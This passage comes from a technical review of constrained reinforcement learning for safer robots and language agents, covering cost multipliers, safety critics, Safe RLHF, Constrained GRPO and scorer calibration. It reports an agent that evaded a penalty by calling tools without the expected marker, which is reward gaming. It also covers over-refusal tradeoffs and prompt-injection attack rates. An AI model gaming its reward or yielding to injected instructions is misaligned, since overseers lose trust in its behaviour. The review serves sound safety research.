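It's unclear how well PID control damps the oscillations described in the previous section. According to Spoor and colleagues, the researchers who proposed it in 2020 found that it made training more stable. But in their own comparison, Spoor and colleagues set the weight on the rate of change to zero and used a tiny weight on the current excess. A cost 20 above the limit would directly add only 0.002 to the multiplier, so they barely tested the parts of PID control that should reduce oscillation.

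Results from Keswani and colleagues suggest that PID control isn't a dependable fix. They tested the plain and PID updates with two learning algorithms on two simulated running robots, again with a cost limit of 25. Both updates met the limit with one algorithm, but with the other, only the plain update did, while the PID update averaged costs of 40 and 45.

### Critics that veto actions during training

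A multiplier discourages unsafe behavior over many attempts, but it can't stop a particular action. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2021) trains a critic to overestimate the chance of failure. If the estimate for a proposed action is too high, the robot draws another action. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2021) instead hands control to a second policy that steers the robot back to safety.

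SEVI, the system by Shithil and Liu, extends the second approach. Its critic estimates both the risk of an action and how much evidence supports that estimate. The recovery policy takes over if the risk is too high or there is too little evidence. Shithil and Liu trained the recovery policy beforehand on human demonstrations, because a robot that experiments near the point of failure can damage itself.

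Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on a real robot arm that had to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of a motherboard. Without a veto, the arm caused an average of 56 unsafe events in a three-hour training session and finished with a 71% success rate. An older type of critic that estimated only risk, paired with the same recovery policy, reduced this to 35 events with 68% success. With SEVI, the arm caused 15 events and reached 83% success. Removing SEVI's uncertainty check raised the count to 32 and lowered success to 66%, so nearly all of the improvement over the older critic came from the check's ability to recognize unfamiliar situations.

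In familiar conditions, the critic flagged 82% of the trajectories that ended in a violation, but it flagged only 57% when the cable layouts were different and there were distracting objects on the table.

Fifteen unsafe events per session may be acceptable when the usual damage is a bent connector, but not when it is a deleted database. A veto is easier to apply to software in one respect, though, because refusing a delete command leaves the data intact, while a robot arm already pressing on a connector needs a safe way to back off.

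A veto can also be used as a training signal. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* assigns a cost of 1 to each of the safety system's interventions and trains the policy to keep the number of interventions below a limit. An agent could learn from blocked tool calls in the same way, without executing them.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models are the robotic systems most similar to language agents. They take camera images and an instruction such as "find a bed" and produce movements, and most build on large pretrained models. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the multiplier method to one of these models in simulated homes.

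The homes contained hazards, including narrow corners, fragile objects, hot stoves and knives balanced on table edges. Each violation had a cost of 1, and the cost limit was 20% of the cost the robot reached when trained only for success. Training took 15 million steps for the simpler tasks and 25 million for the hardest, finding an object and picking it up.

| Task | Trained for success only | Fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
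|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% success, cost 12.4 | 75.0% success, cost 4.8 | 86.5% success, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% success, cost 7.1 | 91.8% success, cost 7.5 | 92.8% success, cost 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% success, cost 43.4 | 45.0% success, cost 18.2 | 63.7% success, cost 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, cost was 83.58% lower than with training for success only, and the success rate was about three percentage points higher. This is some of the best evidence that a large pretrained model can become much safer without becoming less useful. The fixed penalty reduced success in two tasks and did not reduce cost in the third.

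When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in simple one-room homes without the planted hazards, its cost in the object-finding task was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and its success rate fell to 64.5%. This supports filling a language agent's sandbox with dangers that are uncommon in real accounts.

The limit did not hold when the surroundings changed. For object finding, the limit was about 2.3, which is 20% of the original cost. New colors, lighting or materials raised the average cost to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the limit but still far below the cost without a constraint.

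A low cost can also mislead, because it may reflect either a safer route to the goal or an attempt that ended before the robot got there (*A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, 2026). *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) avoids this problem by counting an attempt as successful only if the robot reaches the goal without a violation. By that standard, SafeVLA succeeded in 34% of find-and-pick-up attempts, compared with 63.7% by the ordinary measure. The two figures come from separate evaluations, but they suggest that many completed tasks included a violation.

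Tayal and Nambi's own method uses a critic to decide what the robot should learn from each situation. If the critic estimates that the robot can stay safe, training optimizes only for reward; otherwise, it optimizes only for regaining safety. This raised violation-free success on the same task to 49% and cut the average cost from 9.0 to 5.5. After training, the robot acts without the critic, so nothing checks its actions.

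*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot inside a video model, which predicts what the robot's camera would see after each movement. One learned estimator scores progress on the task, and another predicts the chance of touching an obstacle. Training compares 16 imagined attempts at a time, using an adaptation of Constrained GRPO, a version of GRPO with a cost limit. The training data for each group of four tasks included 750 simulated attempts with collisions and 750 without.

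In simulation, the robot completed 53.25% of its tasks without a collision, compared with 45% for SafeVLA. When the obstacles were in new positions, the results were almost identical, at 49.62% and 49.50%. On a real robot, collision-free success was 70%, compared with 36% for SafeVLA, though each figure comes from only 50 trials.

Most of the improvement in simulation came from completing more tasks. Averaged over the 16 individual tasks, the collision rate was 27% for SafeDojo and 29% for SafeVLA, down from 36% for the model that both methods started from. AEGIS, a run-time filter, had the lowest collision rate, at 18.5%, but cut task success from 52% to 32%.

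The SafeDojo robot kept colliding even though its predicted cost was 0.10, below the limit of 0.20. That cost was a learned model's estimate of the riskiest moments in imagined attempts, and *SafeDojo* acknowledges that keeping this estimate under the limit does not establish that the robot meets the real limit. On one task, the rate of collision-free success also depended on the multiplier's starting value, and was 38% with 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6.

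### What carries over to software

The basic method should carry over to language agents, because the multiplier update needs only a measured cost and a trainable policy. Its success on large pretrained robot models is encouraging. But these experiments had several advantages that an agent with access to a command line or a bank account may lack.

A simulator can report danger at every step, often before any harm occurs. To test how much this matters, Tayal and Nambi replaced a graded danger score with a signal that changed only on collision. Violation-free success fell from 54% to 31% in one setting and from 45% to 25% in another. Safety costs also fell in these settings, so the robots became safer but less useful, like an agent that refuses too often. Success barely changed in a third setting and rose from 49% to 60% in a fourth.

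The graded scores came from a model judge that rated camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle was. A judge could rate an agent's tool calls similarly, which might give the agent a signal at every step. This could be harder than rating images, which usually show how close an obstacle is. A list of idle storage volumes, for example, may not show which ones hold data that somebody needs.

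The robots also violated their constraints often enough to learn from the results. Before constrained training, the object-finding robot incurred a cost of about 13.5 per attempt. Even SafeVLA's lowest average cost, 0.37 per attempt, is several hundred times a limit of one loss in a thousand tasks. The robot experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether training can meet a limit that strict. Tayal and Nambi note that their method needs enough experience near the safety boundary, which is hard to get when unsafe events are very rare.

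The robots also had much simpler choices. The simulated home robot had 20 possible actions, and the robot in Safety Gymnasium's navigation tasks had two controls, one for turning and one for moving forward or backward. AWS's tool for agents offers more than 15,000 operations, most of which accept many different arguments. A critic can often evaluate an unfamiliar robot movement based on similar movements in its training data. Relying on similar examples is riskier for tool calls, because changing one character can select a different database.

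Resetting after a failure may be easier in software, however. *Physical AI* observes that attempts on real robots take time, equipment and often human supervision. A failure can also cause lasting damage. A developer testing a software agent can let it act in a copy of a virtual machine and restore the original state if it breaks something. At one second per tool call, 35 million calls would take about 405 days on one machine but less than 10 hours on 1,000 copies, not counting the time the model needs to write the calls. A copy can also run the same software as the real system, whereas a robot simulator only approximates friction and contact.

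Copying the system would also help with rare violations, because a developer could start thousands of attempts just before a dangerous decision. This is a strong reason to expect that language agents can get enough practice, as long as the consequences stay inside the copy. Payments and emails have consequences outside it, so the developer has to simulate the bank or the recipient. The agent will learn the wrong lesson if the simulated bank refunds mistaken transfers that a real one would not.

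## Evidence from constraints on language models' answers

Researchers first applied cost limits to language models in chatbots. In a typical experiment, the model writes one answer to one request, and other models score it for helpfulness and harm. The model uses no tools, so nothing outside the conversation changes. These experiments are still relevant to agents because they use the same training algorithms and the same kind of cost, a number that a model estimates from text.

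### Safe RLHF and its critics

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing two answers to the same request. A reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to score well with that model. If people give only one overall preference, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked for separate rankings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The two rankings disagree when someone asks how to become a serial killer, because a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless. Separate questions also made raters agree with each other more often, 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% on a single overall preference.

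A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned from the harm rankings. The raters also labeled each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The cost model learned to give the more harmful of two answers a higher cost, and to give unsafe answers positive costs and safe answers negative ones. PPO training then used a multiplier to combine the two models' scores.

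Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) explain that this limit is hard to enforce with neural networks because it covers every possible response. Dai and colleagues therefore limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. These gains can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because from the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the successful attacks to its training prompts. A comparison with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the multiplier's effect. The lowest and highest penalties sacrificed either helpfulness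 or harmlessness for the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still did worse than the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

A limit on average cost is weaker here than in the storage example because costs can be negative. Three harmless answers with a cost of −2 each can offset a harmful one with a cost of +5, for an average of −0.25. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and reports that about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe at the end of Safe RLHF training. It proposes replacing every negative cost with zero, so the average can reach zero only if no answer has a positive cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) says that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to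 meet even the average limit, and proposes a method that does.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) criticize the cost model itself in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. The model has to rank any two answers by harm, even if both are harmless, which raises the cost of the one ranked as more harmful. They argue that these rankings can outweigh the safety labels, since five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels. In their example, a safe answer gets a cost of +0.1, which classifies it as unsafe.

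The example differs slightly from the method it is used to criticize. In the formula that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison includes the safety labels of both answers, so an answer's label is counted once for each comparison it appears in. With that correction, ranking still raises the safe answer's cost, but only to −0.45, which is below zero and therefore still classified as safe.

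In Pandit and colleagues' test on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own data, the original cost model recognized all 534 unsafe answers but marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe, for an accuracy of 58%. Dai and colleagues reported between 85% and 96% for their cost models. The two papers may have used different versions of the model or different cutoffs. A replacement that Pandit and colleagues trained only on safe and unsafe labels wrongly flagged 22 safe answers and missed 8 unsafe ones.

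They also replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit. Training maximizes

J_R(π) − λ max(0, J_C(π) − d)

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε as long as the penalty λ is at least R/ε. With a maximum reward of 1, this bound guarantees an excess of no more than 0.001 when the penalty is at least 1,000. In their experiments, a penalty of 30 already kept all answers in the safe region but made many of them less helpful. They therefore chose a moderate penalty by trial, which brings back the hand tuning that the multiplier had replaced.

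Human evaluators compared all four combinations of cost model and training rule. With the original cost model and training rule, 64.0% of answers were safe. Changing only the training rule, to a fixed penalty, raised this to 70.3%. Changing only the cost model raised it to 75.3%, and changing both raised it to 93.6%. The cost model, which measures harm, therefore made more difference than the training rule, which enforces the limit. But the prompts came from the same collection as the new cost model's training data, which may have favored that model.

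Other successors to Safe RLHF do not use a separate cost model. Du and colleagues train directly on people's comparisons, and so train two models instead of three. This saves memory but leaves no cost model for run-time checks.

### Adding a cost to GRPO

Safe RLHF used PPO, but many developers now train language models with GRPO. In symbols, an attempt's GRPO score, or advantage, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

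where r_i is the reward of attempt i and r stands for the rewards of the whole group. The obvious way to add a limit is to subtract the cost, times its multiplier, from the reward and put the result into this formula. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that this distorts the multipliers.

Let λ_R be the weight on the reward and λ_C the weight on the cost. The combined signal is S = λ_R R − λ_C C, and its normalized form is

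A = (λ_R σ_R / σ_S) Z_R − (λ_C σ_C / σ_S) Z_C

Here Z_R and Z_C are the reward and cost after separate normalization, and each σ is a standard deviation within the group. The effective weights therefore depend on how much the rewards and costs vary, and may be quite different from one group to the next. Suppose the weights are 0.9 on reward and 0.1 on cost, which should favor reward by nine to one. If rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1 and costs have one of 0.5, the effective ratio is 0.09 to 0.05, or less than two to one.

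Another problem is that the shared denominator σ_S depends on all the weights, so raising one multiplier also changes the effective weights of the reward and every other constraint.

Constrained GRPO normalizes the reward and each cost first and combines them afterward:

A = λ_R Z_R − λ_C Z_C

The multipliers are now the actual weights. *SafeDojo*, the robot system from the previous section, uses the same order. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the new formula doesn't exactly preserve the original constrained problem.

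Normalizing costs within a group removes the size of a loss, which matters for tail risk. If one payment attempt in a group of eight loses money and the others lose nothing, its normalized cost is about 2.65 whether it lost $10 or $2,000. The multiplier update can still use the dollar amounts.

Girgis and colleagues tested both orders in a gridworld, a simple simulation in which an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid to reach a goal. A fifth of the squares were lava, and the agent also had to keep its battery charged. The limit on each kind of violation was 1%. When training combined the signals first, violations fell almost to zero early on, even though the multipliers were small. The agent was safer than required, but training was less stable. When training normalized the signals separately, violations rose toward the permitted 1%.

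In the second test, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters planned a car's path in a driving simulation. The model had to avoid causing collisions, stay within the drivable area and drive in the correct direction, each in at least 99% of scenarios. The table shows results on difficult test scenarios, first from real scenes and then from artificial ones that test recovery from errors.

| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Correct direction | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, artificial scenes |
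|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalized first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Normalizing before combining improved every figure in the table, but the car still missed all three 99% targets in the real scenes. PPO-Lagrangian, which trains a critic, met one target and nearly met another, and it had the best overall score in the artificial scenes. Combining before normalizing failed in the opposite way from how it failed in the gridworld. The multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet the car still missed that target and kept making more progress along its route by driving less safely.

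The third test used grade-school math problems. Training rewarded short answers and treated correctness as a constraint, to keep the model from sacrificing accuracy for brevity. For a model with 7 billion parameters, normalizing first produced 88.7% correct answers, compared with 73.1% for combining first and 89.1% for PPO-Lagrangian. At 3 billion parameters, the figures were 80.2%, 75.1% and 64.2%, respectively. With normalizing first, constrained GRPO beat PPO-Lagrangian at 3 billion parameters and roughly matched it at 7 billion, the largest size tested, without needing a critic.

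### How a biased scorer moves the limit

The gridworld program counted violations exactly, but for most harmful language a developer has to rely on a scoring model's estimate. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows how errors in that estimate can make a constraint fail even if the scoring model is good at distinguishing better answers from worse ones.

Han trained a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters to answer requests that combined text and images. The constraints allowed the model to give harmful help on at most 10% of harmful requests and to refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. A second model, with 4 billion parameters, read each answer and estimated the probability of each failure.

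Training uses these probabilities to compare answers to the same request and to update a multiplier. The comparison depends only on their order. The update depends on the difference between their average and the limit, so the average has to equal the real failure rate. A scorer can rank answers correctly and still get the average wrong, for example by making every probability twice as high as it should be, which doubles the measured failure rate.

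Let h be the true failure rate, b the scorer's average error (its mean bias) and ε the limit. The measured rate is h + b, and the multiplier update is

λ ← λ + η(h + b − ε)

with λ kept between 0 and a maximum, which was 10 in Han's experiments. Ignoring random noise, the multiplier can come to rest in three ways.

| Where the multiplier rests | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and the maximum | h + b = ε | Training enforces a true rate of ε − b |
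| At 0 | h + b ≤ ε | The constraint is off, and the true rate is at most ε − b |
| At the maximum | h + b ≥ ε | The maximum determines the outcome, and the true rate is at least ε − b |

In the first case, the scorer's error changes the limit that training enforces. If the designer sets a 10% limit and the scorer overestimates by 3 points, training enforces a 7% limit. If the scorer underestimates by 3 points, training enforces a 13% limit.

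Han's 10% refusal limit was an extreme case. The model refused 2% of a sample of harmless requests, but the scorer's average was 18%, 16 points too high. The effective limit was therefore 10% − 16% = −6%, which no model can meet. With Han's step size of 0.5, each update should have added about 0.5 × (0.18 − 0.10) = 0.04 to the refusal multiplier, or 3.2 over the 80 updates. The multiplier actually reached 2.8 and was still rising toward its maximum.

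This pressure taught the model to avoid refusing and so worked against the limit on harmful help, although most of the refusals that prompted it hadn't happened. The harm scores had the opposite error early in training. They were 24 points too low, so a 10% limit on harm temporarily allowed 34%.

To check that the bias was responsible, Han distorted the scores without changing their order. These tests used a different scorer, Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for yes-or-no questions. When Han raised every probability to the power 0.3, which turns 0.1 into about 0.5, both multipliers rose to 10. With a power of 3, which turns 0.1 into 0.001, the harm multiplier fell to zero, and harmful answers averaged 12.2% on new prompts, no better than without a limit. Each distortion had the predicted effect in all three training runs.

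For a tool-using agent, underestimating harm is more dangerous than overestimating it. Suppose the agent destroys needed data in 5% of its tasks, but the scorer detects only one loss in five. The measured rate is then 1%, which appears to meet a 2% limit, so the multiplier drops to zero and training stops discouraging the losses.

### How normalization cancels the multiplier

Han's second problem arises even with perfectly accurate scores. On a harmful request, the reward is 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that the answer gives harmful help. The constraint subtracts another λp, so the total is

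r = 1 − (1 + λ)p

Suppose the model writes two answers, with p = 0.2 and p = 0.6. Without a multiplier, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the normalized advantages are +1 and −1. If the multiplier rises to 4, the rewards become 0 and −2. The mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. The multiplier scales both the difference between the rewards and their standard deviation by 1 + λ, so normalization cancels its effect.

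The update therefore keeps raising the multiplier without changing what the model learns. In Han's runs with standard normalization, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm on new prompts averaged 10.2%, compared with 8.9% without a limit.

The cancellation is complete here because reward and cost come from the same score. They are separate in the storage example, but the same cancellation occurs whenever all attempts in a group earn the same reward. Suppose four attempts all finish the task and one destroys needed data. With combined normalization, the destructive attempt has an advantage of −1.73 whether the multiplier is 0.01 or 50, so the size of the multiplier doesn't affect how strongly training discourages that attempt. This would also help explain how small multipliers could drive violations almost to zero in the gridworld.

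One solution is the separate normalization used in Constrained GRPO. Another is to subtract the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation. The two answers then have advantages of ±0.2 without a multiplier and ±1.0 with a multiplier of 4, so increasing the weight fivefold also increases the advantages fivefold. Subtracting only the average also preserves the difference between a $10 loss and a $2,000 loss, so it could work better when losses vary in size. In Han's experiments, however, separate normalization produced less harm but moved the model further from its starting point.

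### Calibrating the scorer

Han corrects bias by calibrating the scores so that their average matches the real rate. A stronger language model labeled several hundred answers from an unconstrained training run, and Han fitted a curve that converts raw scores to calibrated probabilities without reversing their order. About 200 labels per question reduced the bias to around 1 percentage point.

Only the penalty and the multiplier update use the calibrated scores. The reward uses the raw scores, because the fitted curve has flat steps that give different answers the same value, and GRPO can't learn from ties. When Han used calibrated scores in the reward as well, harm rose from 5.7% to 7.0% in a test with Jev.

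Here are the main results, averaged over three training runs. Training used separate normalization, except in the run without a limit, which used standard GRPO. The harm tests used 1,037 adversarial prompts that the model had not trained on.

| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| 10% limits, raw scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| 10% limits, calibrated scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |

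Calibration reduced harm more than adding the limits did, and it led to less harm than the other two methods in every run. It also tripled refusals on 100 harmless requests chosen to look risky, to 4.0%, which is only about four requests per run and well below the 10% limit. The 4.0% comes from a table in Han's paper, while the paper's summary gives a refusal rate of at most 2% on 400 harmless requests. Both figures can be true, because the 400 appear to combine these 100 requests with 300 others that the model almost never refused.

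Instructing the model to decline harmful requests, without extra training, did worse overall. It reduced harm to 5.0%, about the same as the calibrated limit, but the model refused 25% of the harmless requests that looked risky.

The results give less evidence about whether training can hit a chosen limit. Even without a limit, harm on the new prompts was 8.9%, already below 10%. In one calibrated run, the harm rate on training prompts was 3.2% over the last 20 updates. That is within the limit but far from the 10% at which the multiplier should settle, so 80 updates were probably too few. When Han set three limits with Jev as the scorer, harm fell as the limit tightened, from 12.0% with a 20% limit to 7.6% with 10% and 6.5% with 5%. The run with the 5% limit missed its target, and its multiplier was still rising when training ended.

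The rate of harmful answers also exceeded the limit under new kinds of attack. On HADES, a benchmark that hides harmful requests in altered images, the calibrated model gave harmful answers 12.8% of the time, still well below the 28.9% for standard GRPO.

Calibration depends on which answers are labeled. Han sampled answers throughout training because the bias in the harm scores changed as the model changed. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) explains why a narrower sample can fail. If the scorer overrates answers that the original model rarely writes, labeling only that model's answers will miss the error. Labeling only the trained model's answers will miss the opposite error, because training steers the model away from typical answers that the scorer underrates. The paper's solution is to sample from a distribution that covers both models' answers.

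The labels can also be wrong. One human annotator checked 200 of Han's test answers and found harm in an estimated 11.2%, compared with 9.9% for the model judge that had supplied the labels. The judge detected only 72% of the harmful answers, but false alarms partly offset the misses. A second judge with access to the images was stricter, scoring one calibrated run at 12.6% harm where the first had scored it at 7.1%. Calibration helped according to both judges' scores, but only the first judge's scores put the model below 10%.

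*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a way to correct such estimates by combining many labels from a model judge with a few trusted ones, using bounds on how often the judge misses harm or raises false alarms. Developers would first have to measure those errors. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 describe training with model judges but not whether the judges' scores are calibrated.

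A remaining bias of 1 percentage point is tolerable when the limit is 10%, but it is ten times a limit of one data loss per thousand tasks. If the scorer overestimates the rate of loss by 1 point, the agent cannot meet that limit. If it underestimates the rate by 1 point, the agent can destroy data in 1.1% of tasks and still appear to meet it. Reducing the bias to a tenth of the limit could take around 100,000 labels, for the same reason that rare violations are hard to count.

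### What single answers leave untested

Safe RLHF was limited to single-turn conversations, which Dai and colleagues list as a limitation, and Han's model also wrote one answer at a time. In both cases, the harm is in the answer itself. Han's scorer wasn't given the images, because an answer that gives dangerous instructions usually spells them out. But the harm of a delete command often isn't visible in its text, so a scorer that works well on answers may do much worse on tool calls.

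Experiments on single answers also don't test delayed consequences. Each answer receives one harm score as soon as it is complete, so training never has to link a loss to a much earlier action. Over a long task, small risks add up. If each of 30 tool calls had an independent 1% chance of causing a loss, about 26% of tasks would include at least one loss.

The requests in these experiments don't depend on what the model writes, but an agent's actions change the files, accounts and messages it encounters next. Han's harm scores drifted during training even with a fixed set of prompts. The drift could be worse for an agent, and labels collected earlier would correct less of it.

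Han also knew in advance which requests were harmful, so the harm limit applied to those and the refusal limit to the harmless ones. That division doesn't work for the storage task, because the request to delete unused disks is legitimate and the danger depends on what the agent finds. Within the same task, the agent may have to delete one disk and leave the next one alone.

Refusing is also safer for a chatbot than for an agent. A chatbot that declines to answer changes nothing, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave customers without a working copy. The agent's cost function therefore has to penalize unfinished work as well as forbidden actions.

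Finally, nobody acted on the answers in these tests. The harm rates measure how often the models produced text that could help someone do damage, but a person would still have to read that text and act on it. With an agent, software can execute harmful output before anyone reads it.

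## Evidence from training agents that use tools

Training an agent on whole tasks exposes it to changing situations and delayed losses, which training on single answers leaves out. A direct test of constrained reinforcement learning in this setting would measure harm as a separate cost, set a limit on it, adapt a multiplier to enforce that limit, and train a cost critic to predict the harm.

### How direct the evidence is

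Four recent studies include safety in the reward. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent for executing, refusing or asking first, depending on the kind of request. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge to compare attempts at the same task. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) grades each attempt against a checklist. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

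Five other papers set real limits, mostly on resources. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits how often a customer-service agent gives out vouchers. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) limits an agent's tokens, tool calls or steps. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reduces fees while keeping answers reliable. For agents that use websites, *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model* (Ma, Yue and colleagues, 2026) and *Dual-Constrained Agentic PPO for Web Agents* (Dubois, Moreau and Lefèvre, 2026) combine limits on resources with a penalty for failures.

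| Study | Separate cost | Stated limit | Adaptive multiplier | Learned cost critic | Trains a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Agarwal and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Loye and colleagues | No, safety scores join the reward | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kang and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | Vouchers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
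| Lamb and colleagues | Tokens, calls or steps | Yes | In two of the rewards tested | No | Yes |
| Si and colleagues | Missed correct answers | Yes | Yes, recomputed at each update | Yes | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Requests, delay and failures | Yes | Yes | No, one critic blends cost and reward | No |
| Dubois and colleagues | Calls, delay and fees | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

None of the nine papers trains a language model with all four features and with harm as the cost. Almost all the evidence about harm comes from composite rewards, which combine safety and task success into one number. The papers that test limits apply them to vouchers, tokens and similar costs that a program can count exactly.

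### Rewards for acting, refusing or asking

Sha and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, sort requests into benign, malicious and sensitive. For a benign request, the agent earns the reward by making a well-formed tool call without asking first. For a malicious one, it must refuse and call nothing. For a sensitive one, such as deleting temporary files, it must ask for approval and then obey the answer:

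R = F × 1[asked and ((yes and acted) or (no and did not act))]

F is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise, and the second factor is 1 if the condition in brackets holds. The agent gets no reward if it fails any check. A similar rule applies when a tool returns a malicious reply, in which case the agent must warn the user and wait for an answer.

An early version of the reward for malicious requests penalized outputs that contained the formal marker of a tool call, so the model tried to call tools without the marker. Sha and colleagues fixed this by training a classifier to recognize a real refusal.

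The table shows scores out of 100 before and after training against both malicious users and malicious tools. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests, the study's own test | 0.9 → 99.9 | 5.6 → 99.2 |
| Sensitive requests, own test | 0 → 97.3 | 0 → 86.2 |
| Risky requests, public benchmark | 15.3 → 50.1 | 31.9 → 43.5 |
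| Legitimate tasks, own test | 56.0 → 92.5 | 75.0 → 94.6 |
| Function calling, public benchmark | 95.3 → 91.3 | 95.5 → 67.3 |

The agents did almost perfectly on the study's own safety tests, whose prompts came from the same language model as the training prompts. They did much worse on the public benchmark, which suggests that they partly learned the style of the training data. The larger model also lost 28 points on the public test of function calling, although Sha and colleagues conclude that utility doesn't fall significantly. That test doesn't distinguish losses due to over-refusal from those due to badly written calls.

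Improving one kind of safety worsened another. When the larger model was trained only against malicious users, the success rate of attacks through tool replies rose from 12.4% to 51.4%. Training against both threats lowered it to 3.0%, but the model then scored 43.5 instead of 88.8 on risky user requests. A CMDP could set a separate limit for each kind of harm, so a developer would at least see which kind of safety had declined during training.

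### Comparing attempts with each other

In Agarwal and colleagues' system, the agent can write out a safety check before it acts, and it can call a refusal tool that ends the task. Training uses GRPO on about 2,000 tasks, with four attempts at each. A model judge compares each pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie, so it can earn up to 3. It can earn up to 2 more for correct formatting, and it loses points for turns longer than 400 tokens.

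Comparing pairs of attempts lets the judge take timing into account. Suppose one attempt refuses an attacker's instruction immediately, while another follows it for several steps and then stops. They may end in the same state, but the first is safer. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a single score for each attempt instead, it refused 79% of malicious tasks, compared with 87% under pairwise comparison.

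The drawback is that these rewards don't measure the absolute level of harm. Four attempts make six pairs, and each pair is worth exactly one point, so the average reward is always 1.5, whether all four attempts are careful or all four delete the accounts. A multiplier update compares a measured rate of harm with the limit, so a developer would have to measure that rate separately.

The results differed considerably across three models. A prompt injection is an attacker's instruction inserted into what the agent reads. In a direct injection, the instruction is in the user's prompt.

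| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on malicious tasks | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| Malicious tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% |
| Successful direct injections | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% |
| Benign tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |
| Benign tasks completed | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% |

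Phi-4 became much more useful and somewhat less safe. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as correcting each model's main weakness, which is a fair description for Phi-4, since it had refused 43% of legitimate tasks. But nobody had decided beforehand how much safety to give up, so the judge's preferences and the model's starting point determined the tradeoff. If the designer had set a limit of, say, 20% on successful injections, the result of 28% would have counted as a failure.

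It's also unclear how much the explicit safety check contributed. After training, Qwen3 wrote a check in only 0.1% of its turns. It seems to have completed many more tasks because it stopped producing runaway reasoning, since its average turn on benign tasks shrank from 1,172 tokens to 262. Giving GPT-4o the check and the refusal tool, without any training, cut its harm score from 0.31 to 0.07 but raised its refusals of benign tasks from 0% to 19%.

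### Checklists as rewards

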